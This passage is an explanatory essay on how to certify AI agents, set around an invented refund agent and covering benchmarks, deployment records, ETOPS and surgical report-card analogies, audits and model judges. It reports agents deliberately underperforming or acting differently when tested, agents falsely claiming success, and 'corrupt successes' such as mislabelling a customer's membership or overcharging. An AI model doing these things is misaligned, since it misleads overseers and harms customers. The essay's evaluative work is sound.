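Most of this research is about whether models follow rules, not whether they are skilled. Recognising a test won't help the refund agent calculate a voucher if it doesn't know how. But the agent might deliberately do worse than it could, a possibility Anthropic raises in a risk report described in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. It might also check the refund terms more carefully than it usually would. Using real past requests instead of obviously invented customers should reduce both problems, though it may not remove them.

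### Passing the test and doing the job

An agent can behave as it usually does on a fair test, pass it, and still produce work that nobody wants. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

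METR also gave the maintainers 47 repairs by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of these, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the fault or broke other code, while others worked but did not meet the project's standards.

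METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't do acceptable work. Each had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after criticism. Better instructions might also have solved many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later ones may do better. For a certifier, however, the instructions are part of the agent, so if an agent needs better instructions to succeed, the certifier should certify it only once it has them.

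The two investigations of SWE-bench Verified reached different conclusions about how often its tests reject valid repairs. METR looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid repair among them for only one problem. OpenAI found flawed tests or descriptions in most of the problems it audited. The difference may come from the samples, since METR's covered only three of the 12 projects and OpenAI selected problems a strong model had struggled with.

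The 68% is also a reason to be cautious about deployment records. If the retailer counted a refund as successful whenever an employee approved it, an agent could do good work and still have a poor record because employees disagreed with each other. The outcomes of real work are better evidence than test scores only if someone can determine them reliably.

### No record without deployment

A more basic problem with a deployment record is that an agent must do real work before it has one. If the retailer certified agents only on their records and let only certified agents handle refunds, no new agent could ever start. Letting uncertified agents start would put the first customers at risk. The same problem would arise whenever a new agent replaced the old one.

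Records are also incomplete because they contain only the situations that users create and the failures that monitoring detects, as OpenAI points out. A safeguard that blocks an action also prevents anyone from learning what would have followed. For example, if the payment system rejects every refund above €500, the record of completed payments can't show whether the agent would have made larger overpayments. Laboratories usually can't share private conversations with outsiders, according to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, so an independent certifier may not see the record at all.

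One partial solution is to simulate the deployment. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company replays earlier users' conversations, with precautions for their privacy, and has a new model write the next response. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI tried this with four models and about 1.3 million conversations. Before seeing any data from real use of GPT-5.4, the researchers committed to predictions of how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur.

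*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. In the simulation, the models also reasoned about being tested roughly as rarely as they did in real use. These results are encouraging, but a certificate has to state the rate itself, which is harder to predict than whether it will rise or fall.

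Rehearsal is harder for agents because they act on other software, which has to respond. OpenAI uses another language model to imitate those responses, but inconsistencies in them can reveal that the situation is artificial. The retailer could instead replay last year's refund requests against a copy of its payment system, since it already knows the correct payments for most of them. But if the agent asked a question that staff had not asked, no real customer could answer it.

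Tuan and Sanyal generate test cases from a formal description of an industry's rules instead of from past work. Each certificate applies to one version of an agent and gives a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected. In a pilot with 1,800 generated scenarios, the method covered 48.3% of the relevant legal requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios based on imagined types of user. Its advantage over asking a language model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. More than half of the requirements remained untested, so a certificate based on such a simulation should list the ones that were tested.

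### Twin-engine airliners over the ocean

Aviation regulators have faced the same circular problem for decades. If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails over the ocean, the other has to bring it to an airport, so for many years the FAA, the US aviation regulator, generally prohibited these aircraft from flying more than an hour from a suitable airport without special authorisation. Flights beyond this limit became known as extended operations, or ETOPS. A manufacturer could hardly prove its aircraft's reliability on such routes if nobody was allowed to fly them.

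The FAA rule *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (Federal Register, 2007) covers the approval of both aircraft and engines. The aircraft requirements, in the FAA's *Appendix K*, give manufacturers three ways to gain approval.

The first relies on service experience. The worldwide fleet with the same combination of airframe and engine must accumulate at least 250,000 engine-hours. These hours can all come from routes where an airport is always close, rather than from ocean flights. The engines' rate of in-flight shutdowns, averaged over 12 months, must also stay below a limit that depends on how far from an airport, in flying time, the aircraft may fly.

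| Longest diversion allowed | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent number in 250,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 |

The FAA may accept fewer hours if, for example, the manufacturer has relevant experience with another aircraft, but a significant part of the experience must still come from the aircraft it wants to certify. The 250,000-hour figure is older than the rule. vLex's *Airworthiness standards*, which reproduces special conditions for the Boeing 777, cites earlier FAA guidance that normally required that many hours for 120-minute approval.

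The service-experience method requires more than a good record. The manufacturer must list every shutdown with its circumstances and cause, and in many cases show that it has an effective remedy. It must also make a test flight in which the crew diverts with one engine out and other serious failures, a rare event that the record may not contain.

The second method, Early ETOPS, has no minimum number of service hours. The manufacturer must correct relevant problems from its earlier aircraft and show that the new design should prevent shutdowns. If it shows this by analysis, the target rates are the same 0.02 and 0.01 as for aircraft with a service record. It must also run the propulsion system in a long test, then take it apart completely and inspect the pieces. It must fly the longest diversions it wants approved, some with one engine shut down. After approval, it must continue to report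 and resolve problems in service, under a US regulation republished on the website CustomsMobile.

The third method combines the other two. It requires most of the design work and testing from Early ETOPS, but only 15,000 engine-hours, 6% of the usual number. An engine with a shutdown rate of 0.05 would have no shutdowns in 15,000 hours about 47% of the time, so these hours can't establish a rate of 0.02. They can reveal problems that the tests missed, but the approval depends mainly on the tests and the analysis. All three methods were still in force in September 2026, according to the version on CustomsMobile.

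A retailer could copy the idea of gathering experience where failures do little harm. But flying over land strains an engine in much the same way as flying over the ocean, whereas simple refunds don't require the same abilities as complex ones, on which the invented agent did much worse. The retailer should therefore limit the harm from mistakes without making the work easier. It could let the agent handle complex requests for small sums, or have staff approve each payment at first, and then extend the agent's permissions as its record grows.

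Early ETOPS approval is harder to copy for AI agents. Engineers can take an engine apart and usually explain why it stopped, and an engine doesn't run differently because it is on a test stand. Nobody can yet examine a language model as closely, and it may behave differently when tested. An agent that has passed its tests but has no deployment record therefore deserves less confidence than a new airliner with early ETOPS approval.

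### Using both

The choice depends on what the certifier needs to know and on how much a failure would cost.

| Situation | Evidence to use first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is new | A private test, then replayed cases or shadow mode | No customer is harmed by a failure |
| A buyer is comparing several agents | The same test for each | Differences in workload don't affect the ranking |
| A known situation is important but rare | A test that stages it | It may never occur in the record |
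| One failure could do lasting harm | Tests, with strict limits on what the agent can do | Waiting for a failure would cost too much |
| A certificate must state the success rate in current work | A deployment record with checked outcomes | It contains real requests and consequences |
| Nobody knows how the agent might fail | A deployment record and adversarial testing | Users create situations that examiners don't foresee |

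Tests and deployment records can also improve each other. In July 2026, after incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into new tests. It found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. When testing the next version of its agent, the retailer could likewise include every kind of refund the current version got wrong.

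In the other direction, a test result can serve as a starting estimate, which the record then revises. Suppose an agent got *a* of *m* test cases right, and later *b* of *n* checked real cases. The certifier chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which states how much of a real case each test case is worth. The combined estimate is

estimated success rate = (*wa* + *b*) / (*wm* + *n*).

This method applies Bayes' rule with the test results as the prior, the estimate held before seeing the deployment record. Giving test cases a weight of 1 counts them the same as real ones, and a weight of 0 ignores them.

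Suppose the retailer had tested its agent on 100 complex refunds before the twelve weeks began. The agent reported all 100 as completed, and 90 were correct. Suppose also that, of the 200 real completions the retailer checked, 14 of the first 20 were correct, with the total still 160, as described earlier.

| Complex completions checked | Record alone | Test at a weight of 0.1 | Test at a weight of 1 |
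|---|---|---|---|
| None | No estimate | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 20, of which 14 correct | 70.0% | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| 200, of which 160 correct | 80.0% | 80.5% | 83.3% |

At full weight, the test result would have hidden most of the early warning. A weight of 0.1 still gives the retailer a starting estimate, but lets 20 real refunds lower it considerably. The best way to choose the weight is to check how well the same test predicted earlier agents' records. If it consistently scored those agents too high, the certifier should also lower the starting estimate, because a smaller weight only makes the error fade sooner.

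The certifier should fix the test's weight before seeing the deployment record. Otherwise, a company with a good test score and a poor record could argue for a large weight. A cautious certifier can leave the test out of the final figure and use it only to decide whether the agent may start work. After 200 checked refunds, a test with a weight of 0.1 changes the estimate by only half a percentage point.

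## Deciding what to count

The invented refund record supports several success rates. Of the 400 reported completions that the retailer checked, 88.5% were correct. If the retailer weights its results for simple and complex requests by each type's share of all 1,900 reported completions, the estimated rate is about 94%. If it also counts the 100 requests that went to staff, the agent correctly completed about 89% of the requests it received. A company that saw these figures before choosing one would probably choose the highest. The certifier should therefore write down its counting rules before the record begins, or at least before anyone looks at the outcomes.

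### The agent and the kind of task

The rules should first identify the whole agent, because its performance depends on more than its language model. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) compared 14 agents on AppWorld, the simulated everyday apps described earlier. Each agent combined one of four language models with one of four control programs. The best agent on payment tasks and the best on music tasks both used GPT-4o, but with different control programs. A new model version normally starts a new record. The rules should also state how much people help the agent. If staff approve every payment, the record describes the agent under that supervision.

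The certifier then defines the kinds of task, using only features that are visible before the agent starts. The retailer's distinction between simple and complex requests meets this condition. If the retailer sorted requests afterwards, by how long they took or whether the agent needed help, some simple requests that the agent had mishandled would be counted as complex. The success rate for simple requests would then rise even though the agent's work had not improved.

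### A result that matters

A certifier can measure something accurately and still miss the result people care about. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, before the tools had spread as widely.

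Developers who used code completion, agents that worked alongside them and agents that worked alone made 180% more commits (recorded changes to code). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that people can install). Counting lines of code would have made the gain look even larger, since agents that worked alongside developers increased the number of lines by 741% and releases by 20%.

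The 180% increase in commits includes the effect of agents that work alone, but the 30% increase in releases does not. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for these agents because they cannot release software directly. Without them, the increase in commits was 140%, still far more than the increase in releases. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps generally grew, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase in any of the four.

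These figures do not show that the agents wrote bad code. Demirer and colleagues think the main obstacle is that people still have to review, test and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that extra code can make up for only a little of a shortage of reviewers. At zero, it could not make up for any of it. However, they could judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, so poor quality may also play a part.

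Early measures, such as lines of code, are easy to credit to the agent but are weak evidence of its usefulness. Later ones, such as an app's popularity, matter more but depend on many other people. A good compromise for a certifier is the latest result that still depends mainly on the agent. For the refund agent, that result is a correct payment. Closing a case is too early, since the agent can do that without paying, and whether the customer shops there again is too late, because that also depends on prices and products.

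### Successes by forbidden means

An agent can also reach the right result in a way its operator would never accept. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this a corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion*. They gave three models simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, which scores each task as a success or failure largely by checking what the agent changed in a database.

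The researchers then had GPT-5 read the full transcripts together with the company's policy. It assessed whether the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, done what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Each of these six requirements received a 1 if the agent met it and a 0 if it did not. Their stricter measure multiplies everything together:

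success with procedure = task success × the six marks

One zero is enough to turn a success into a failure.

| Model | Retail success | Retail, with procedure | Airline success | Airline, with procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and the type of task, involved at least one procedural violation. Counting these violations also changed the ranking. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 did better than Kimi-K2-Thinking by the benchmark's own measure but worse by the stricter one.

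In one case, an airline customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but transferred her to staff with a note calling her a Gold member. The benchmark required only that the agent look up the account and leave the database unchanged, so the run counted as a success. Anyone who trusted the note might have given her compensation she was not entitled to. In another case, a customer agreed to pay $69, but the agent charged $209.

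Other violations were much less serious, such as stating a cancellation rule without pointing to the policy. The formula gives every violation the same weight, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Their figures also depend on the judgments of GPT-5, which assessed its own transcripts among others. The researchers manually confirmed 89% of a random sample of 150 reported errors, and about 94% to 95% of the 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had marked as corrupt. These checks show that most of the reported violations were real, but they don't measure how many GPT-5 missed.

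Some of the benchmark's own success conditions were faulty. One customer wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow her to cancel. The agent refused and offered her a new booking, which the policy allowed, and she accepted. The run counted as a success only because the simulation ended before the agent could make the booking. The benchmark would have treated any change to the database as a failure. A success condition therefore has to allow every legitimate outcome of a task. For example, a customer who asks for a refund may decide to exchange the item instead.

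Checking payments would catch the false successes that Advani studied, but not corrupt successes, in which the payment is correct. To catch those, the retailer could add these requirements to its success condition:

"The agent confirmed the customer's identity before opening the account, granted no exception beyond its authority, and told the customer the correct sum."

Each requirement should have a record that shows whether it was met, such as an access log or the messages sent to the customer. The retailer should include a rule only if it would reject a refund for breaking that rule, even when the amount was correct. Otherwise, trivial lapses could outweigh the quality of the work.

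The certifier should publish the success rate both with and without the procedural rules. Suppose the agent had skipped the identity check in 20 of its 160 correct complex refunds. Counting those as failures would lower its success rate on the 200 checked completions from 80% to 70%. By comparing the two rates, the retailer could see that a third of the failures came from procedure and not from wrong payments.

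### Delayed outcomes and the severity of failures

A refund can look correct on the first day and fail later, when a bank returns the money or the customer disputes the sum. The certifier should therefore judge every case after the same waiting period, one long enough for most failures to appear. Surgeons have a similar convention, usually defining an operative death as one that occurs during the hospital stay or within 30 days of surgery (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*). Under this definition, a patient who goes home and dies on day 40 counts as having survived the operation.

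If the retailer waits 30 days before judging each request, it cannot finish counting when the twelve weeks end, because the most recent requests are still open. It should not add the ones that have settled early, because those results will be too favourable if failures take longer to appear than successes. It should wait until every request is 30 days old, and count as failures any that the agent has still not resolved.

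Failures also differ in how much harm they do, so the rules should define grades of severity in advance. The retailer might use one grade for late payments, another for wrong sums that it can correct, and a third for sending money or personal data to the wrong person. It should publish the number of failures in each grade and set a separate limit for the worst grade, because a serious breach could go unnoticed in an average.

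### One score or several

The refund agent does much better on simple requests than on complex ones, so a single score describes neither well. But separate scores leave less evidence for each. Xia and Wang studied a compromise in which results from one skill also count, with a reduced weight, towards the estimate for another. Their formula is

estimated success rate = Σ(*w* × *n* × *s*) / Σ(*w* × *n*).

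The sums run over all the agent's skills. For each skill, *n* is the number of observed tasks, *s* is the success rate on them, and *w* is their weight in the estimate. The skill being estimated has a weight of 1. Giving every other skill a weight of 1 as well produces a single overall score, while giving the others a weight of 0 produces a separate score for each skill. The earlier formula for combining test results with a deployment record works the same way.

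The next table applies it to complex refunds, using the 200 checked simple completions, of which 194 were correct. The first row uses the retailer's actual sample, and the other two assume smaller samples.

| Complex completions checked | Simple results ignored | Simple results at a weight of 0.1 | Simple results at a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, of which 160 correct | 80.0% | 81.5% | 88.5% |
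| 10, of which 8 correct | 80.0% | 91.3% | 96.2% |
| None | No estimate | 97.0% | 97.0% |

To find out when such borrowing helps, Xia and Wang simulated 12 agents with four skills and used the estimates to choose an agent for each skill. They measured how far the chosen agent's true success rate fell short of the best agent's. When the agents had very different strengths and each had attempted only one task per skill, the average shortfall was 17.6 percentage points with fully separate scores and 10.7 points with borrowing from related skills. The advantage disappeared as evidence accumulated. When the agents were similar, a single score was good enough, and when the skills were unrelated, borrowing at a fixed weight made the choices worse.

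The gains on real agents were smaller. In AppWorld, the best single agent completed 48.8% of the tasks, while choosing the best agent for each app would have raised this to 54.2%. Xia and Wang picked each app's best agent from the same results they used to calculate the gain, so part of the gain may be luck. On a harder set of tasks, choosing by app raised the average score by only one percentage point.

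Borrowing is reasonable when a manager has to decide which agent to try on a new kind of work, but it is a poor basis for a certificate. In the bottom row of the table, an agent that has never handled a complex refund gets its success rate on simple refunds as its estimate for complex ones. Reducing the weight on the simple refunds makes no difference, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. A supplier could therefore gain trust for difficult work by having its agent do a little easy work.

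Xia and Wang found that borrowing nothing for an agent with no results of its own in the skill worked, while capping borrowing or limiting the amount of easy work did not. But they note that suppliers can get around this rule with some effort, and the middle row shows why a few results are not much protection, since ten complex refunds, eight of them correct, still become an estimate of 91.3%. A certificate should therefore base its success rate for each skill only on tasks that required that skill. The retailer has checked 200 completions of each kind, so it has little need to borrow.

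### Counting every assigned task

Having defined a success, the certifier must decide which tasks to divide by. The safest rule is to include every task assigned to the agent. The retailer's random samples give these estimates for its 2,000 requests:

| | Simple | Complex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed correctly | 1,533 | 256 | 1,789 |
| Completed wrongly | 47 | 64 | 111 |
| Handed to staff | 20 | 80 | 100 |
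| Assigned | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Correct, as a share of assigned | 95.8% | 64.0% | 89.4% |

If the retailer scored the agent only on the requests it completed, the agent could raise its score by avoiding work. If it handed over all 400 complex requests, 97% of its completions would be correct, up from 94% now, but it would have dealt correctly with only 77% of the requests assigned to it.

Treating every hand-off as a failure creates the opposite incentive. If the agent had attempted the 80 complex requests it handed over and got 20 right, its success rate on complex requests would have risen from 64% to 69%, but another 60 customers would have had wrong refunds. The certificate should therefore state the shares of correct completions, wrong completions and hand-offs separately. A manager with plenty of staff may prefer an agent that hands over more and makes fewer mistakes.

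Some hand-offs are compulsory. If the refund terms reserve all requests above a certain sum for staff, the retailer can exclude these requests from the task definition, since the sum is known before the agent starts. It should not exclude requests merely because the agent handed them off as too difficult. The violations that Cao and colleagues found included unnecessary transfers to staff.

In a refusal, unlike a hand-off, the agent makes the decision itself. Some customers ask for money they are not owed, and refusing them is correct. The success condition should therefore require that no payment is made in those cases, and count a refusal as a failure only if the customer was owed a refund.

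Staff can also correct the agent's mistakes, in which case the payment records will show a correct refund. Suppose staff had quietly corrected 30 of the 64 wrong complex refunds before anyone checked them. The agent's apparent success rate on complex requests would then have been 71.5%, even though its own work was no better. The corrected refunds count as failures if the certificate covers the agent alone, and as successes if it covers the agent together with its supervisors, though the certificate should then say how often people intervened. Either way, the retailer has to record who made each correction.

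The only other requests the count should leave out are those with a fault unrelated to the agent, such as duplicate entries. It should include requests that customers abandon because the agent is slow.

### Surgeons and their published death rates

Surgeons faced similar incentives when US states began publishing death rates for coronary bypass operations. New York published rates for hospitals from December 1990 and for individual surgeons from 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were.

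*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives several reasons why surgeons might avoid the sickest patients even when results are adjusted for risk. A surgeon can see signs of risk that are missing from the state's data, so the adjustment may not fully make up for accepting a difficult case. Weaker surgeons have another reason, because their results look most like those of good surgeons when the patients are healthy. A few unlucky deaths can also ruin a surgeon's reputation, especially when the surgeon's death rate is based on few operations.

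To test this, the researchers needed patients that surgeons could not select. A surgeon can decline to perform a planned bypass, but hospitals generally admit anyone having a heart attack. The researchers therefore followed elderly heart-attack patients in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery. They compared the trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

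After the states began publishing, bypass operations became more common, but only among healthier patients, defined as those who had not been in hospital the year before. Among sicker patients, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and the rate of further heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from a base of 5.5%. The evidence on deaths was weaker and varied with the assumptions. But sicker patients also became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which may have suited them better.

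When the researchers analysed their data as earlier studies had, counting only patients who had surgery, the results seemed to improve, with significantly fewer deaths. Whether the policy looked like a success or a failure therefore depended on which patients they counted.

Dranove and colleagues conclude that publication harmed patients overall, at least in the short run, but other evidence is more favourable. Leivaditis and colleagues cite a study in which New York's risk-adjusted death rate for bypass surgery fell from 4.17% to 2.45% between 1989 and 1992, and both strong and weak performers improved. They judge that public reporting has had modest but meaningful benefits. The New York rates cover only patients who had surgery, so they do not answer the objection about patients whom surgeons turned away. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, also includes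 research from Cleveland that found no clear effect on deaths.

The evidence that surgeons became more selective is stronger than the evidence of overall harm. In a survey that Leivaditis and colleagues describe, 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient who needed a torn aorta repaired, an operation for which the state published no results. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) cites two studies that found both patient selection and better care when report cards were public, and argues that private report cards have less effect on either. Companies would use certificates to win customers, so they would have similar reasons to improve their agents and to choose easy work for them.

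Some of this selection could happen before an agent receives a request. The retailer's software might send difficult customers straight to staff. Even a complete record of the agent's assigned tasks would then contain mostly easy ones. The retailer should therefore also log the requests that never reached the agent, much as Dranove and colleagues followed patients who never had surgery.

Some authorities left heart attacks with cardiogenic shock (in which the heart cannot pump enough blood) out of the published death rates, which reduced the incentive to avoid these very high-risk patients. Leivaditis and colleagues report that this was associated with less avoidance. A certifier can achieve much the same by giving complex requests their own success rate. Accepting complex requests then does not lower an agent's rate for simple ones, and the results on complex requests remain visible.

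### Adjusting for the case mix

Separate rates also allow a buyer to estimate how the agent would do with a different case mix, meaning a different proportion of easy and hard requests. If *c* is the share of complex requests, then

overall success rate = (1 − *c*) × 95.8% + *c* × 64%.

| Share of complex requests | Overall success rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92.6% |
| 20%, as in the twelve weeks | 89.4% |
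| 50% | 79.9% |

The agent's success rate for each kind of request is the same in all three rows, but it would pass a 90% threshold for the overall rate only in the first. An overall rate can even rank a worse agent above a better one. Suppose a rival correctly completes 93% of simple requests and 60% of complex ones, but only 5% of its requests are complex. Its overall rate is about 91%, higher than the refund agent's 89.4%, although it is worse at both kinds of request. To compare them fairly, a buyer should weight both agents' success rates by the same case mix, preferably the mix in its own shop.

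This calculation assumes that a given kind of request is equally difficult at every shop. Dranove and colleagues point out that a hospital's data may record that a patient has diabetes but not how severe it is. "Complex" is similarly broad, covering both a refund split between two cards and a disputed exception to the terms. If most of a new shop's complex requests are disputes, the agent's success rate there could be well below 64%. The certifier can reduce this error by dividing complex requests into narrower groups, but each group needs enough checked cases. Reweighting also cannot estimate the success rate for a kind of request that the agent has never handled.

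## Checking outcomes without relying on the agent

Once the retailer has written its success condition, someone has to check which refunds met it, which requires knowing what each customer received and was owed. Payment records show the amount received. Working out the amount owed means applying the refund terms to the purchase. Ordinary software can do this for most simple requests, but a complex one may need an employee. An auditor who copies the amount owed from the agent's case notes is relying on the agent again, even if the payment data come straight from the bank.

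### Sources of outcome data

The best sources are those over which the agent has the least influence. The table lists them in roughly that order.

| Source | Example | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| System state | The bank's record of a payment | Low, once software makes the comparison | Whether the sum was the right one |
| The affected customer | A reply confirming the refund | Moderate, and many people don't reply | Overpayments, and shortfalls nobody noticed |
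| Later events | A returned payment or a dispute | Low, but slow | Failures that nobody pursues |
| Expert review | An employee works out the sum owed | High | Cases on which experts disagree or err |
| Another model | A language model reads the transcript | Very low | Failures that look like successes |
| The agent | Its own report | Almost nothing | Failures it doesn't admit |

A database entry counts as system state only if the agent could not have written it directly. For example, the "success" entries that agents wrote in AppWorld's database were still self-reports. If the refund agent can set a request's status to "refunded" in the retailer's software, the auditor should ignore that status and check the bank's record.

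Customers are independent of the agent, but while they may complain about receiving €20 too little, they probably won't complain about receiving €20 too much. If the retailer relied on complaints, an agent that regularly overpaid could have an excellent record.

Experts can judge cases that a database can't settle, but the agent's reasoning can mislead them too. An auditor should therefore work out the refund owed before looking at the agent's notes or its payment. Two auditors should also judge some of the same cases independently. If they disagree on one case in ten, the success condition is too vague to support a precise success rate, and the retailer should clarify its terms before it checks more refunds.

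A sensible check on the refund agent would combine several of these sources. The bank's records show what was paid, an employee or a separate program calculates the sum owed, and a 30-day wait reveals any payments that banks return.

### Language models as judges

A language model could read every transcript for very little money, so companies may want to make one their main check. Advani tested this on tau2-bench, the simulated customer-service tasks. Five models read transcripts of about 95 false successes and 105 real successes, and judged whether the agent had completed the task.

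The score was AUROC, the ranking score from the forecasting experiment, which here measures how well a judge's suspicion separates false successes from real ones. A perfect judge scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means the judge tends to be more suspicious of real successes than of false ones. AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, which makes it useful for comparing judges. But a certifier can't work out from AUROC alone how many bad refunds a judge would let through, because that also depends on how suspicious the judge must be before it rejects a case.

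| Judge | Full transcript | Closing message removed | Full task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | Not tested |

Advani also tried giving the judges a checklist, telling them to go through the transcript step by step, and removing everything the agent had written, so that only the user's requests and the software's responses remained. No combination scored above 0.65. The judges did not lack information, since the task specification listed the actions the agent should have taken.

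Confident language seems to have misled the judges. Advani compared their scores for failures that the agent had reported as successes with their scores for failures it had admitted. A good judge would score both kinds equally, but these judges scored the falsely reported successes much more favorably. They were largely repeating the agent's own report, so a certifier who used them as the main check would still be relying on the agent.

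Advani reports that judges also failed on AppWorld, where they saw only the agent's sequence of software calls and scored at most 0.54. This result is much less convincing because the test compared false successes with admitted failures and included no real successes. A judge that correctly called every attempt a failure would have scored 0.5. All five judges also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

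Much simpler programs did better on the customer-service tasks. Advani trained detectors on transcripts with known outcomes, using little more than counts of words and pairs of words. The detectors scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on tasks outside the training data, about the same as a neural network with 184 million parameters. The most informative phrases included "has been", "successfully" and "refund of". Advani had identified the false successes partly by searching for such phrases, which could have inflated the detectors' scores. However, removing the 30 most informative phrases hardly changed the result.

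One detector caught 72% of the false successes when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of cases, and half of the flagged cases were false alarms. Advani reports that the best judge caught only 13% when it flagged the same share. However, the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's cases and about 45% of the judge's. The judge could therefore have caught at most about 22% of the false successes by flagging 10% of its cases. The detector still does better on AUROC, which is a fairer comparison.

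A detector needs checked outcomes before it can work. When Advani trained detectors on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or vice versa, they scored at most 0.69. With 100 checked examples of each kind from the new setting, the best one reached 0.83. Advani also had GPT-4o rewrite admissions of failure as confident claims of success, which changed the verdicts of the detector and two judges in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases. It is therefore reasonable to use a detector to choose which refunds to check first, but not to replace the checks.

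### Auditing a random sample

The certifier should draw the sample from a list that the agent did not compile, such as the web shop's own list of incoming requests. The certifier should pick cases with a random number generator after the agent has finished them, so that neither the agent nor its supplier can know which refunds need special care. Each type of task needs its own sample. A single random sample of 400 from the refund agent's 1,900 reported completions would contain only about 67 complex refunds, too few to judge its performance on the work that most needs checking.

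Auditors will sometimes fail to find a record. If they drop those cases, a supplier could raise its agent's measured success rate by losing the evidence of failures. The certifier can count these cases as failures, or publish two rates, one counting them all as failures and the other counting them all as successes. It should also check a few requests that the agent handed to staff. The retailer checked only requests the agent reported as completed, so it would not have noticed if the agent had paid a customer and then passed the request to staff, who paid again.

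A certifier can combine random and targeted checks if it weights them correctly. Suppose a detector flags the 190 most suspicious of the 1,900 reported completions. The retailer checks all 190 and finds 60 wrong. It then checks a random 200 of the other 1,710 and finds six wrong, or 3%. The estimated number of wrong refunds is 60 plus 3% of 1,710, which is about 111, or 5.8% of the total. Pooling the 390 checks without weighting them would have given an error rate of 17%. The original audit gave the same estimate with 400 checks, but it found only 46 wrong refunds for the retailer to correct, compared with 66 here. To certify simple and complex requests separately, the retailer would have to do this calculation for each type.

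### Correcting a cheap judge

An audit can also measure how often a model judge is wrong. Suppose a judge reads all 1,900 reported completions and passes 95.2% of them. Let *p* be the true success rate, *s* the share of correct refunds that the judge passes, and *f* the share of wrong refunds that it passes. Its overall pass rate *r* is then

*r* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*),

and solving for *p* gives

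*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If the judge passes 95.2% of all refunds, including 98% of correct ones and 50% of wrong ones, the true success rate is (95.2 − 50) / (98 − 50), or 94.2%. If it passes 60% of wrong refunds and the overall pass rate is the same, the true success rate is 92.6%.

The correction matters more for complex requests, because more of them are wrong. Suppose the judge passes 88.4% of the complex completions.

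| Share of wrong refunds that the judge passes | Implied success rate, all completions | Implied success rate, complex completions |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95.2% | 83.4% |
| 50% | 94.2% | 80.0% |
| 60% | 92.6% | 74.7% |

The certifier should measure *f* separately for each type of request, since a judge may be more likely to miss a failure on a complex one. This is difficult when failures are rare. The retailer's audit found only six wrong simple refunds, so a single case would move the estimate of *f* by 17 percentage points. Even with the 40 wrong complex refunds, *f* could easily be 15 points higher or lower than measured, which puts the corrected success rate between about 70% and 85%. Estimating the success rate from the 200 audited refunds alone gives a narrower range.

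A simpler correction avoids this problem. If the judge passes 88.4% of the audited complex refunds but only 80% of all the audited ones are correct, the certifier subtracts the difference, 8.4 points, from the judge's pass rate on the whole record. For a record of many thousand complex refunds, this would improve the estimate about as much as checking another 90 refunds by hand, but for the retailer's 320 it would help very little.

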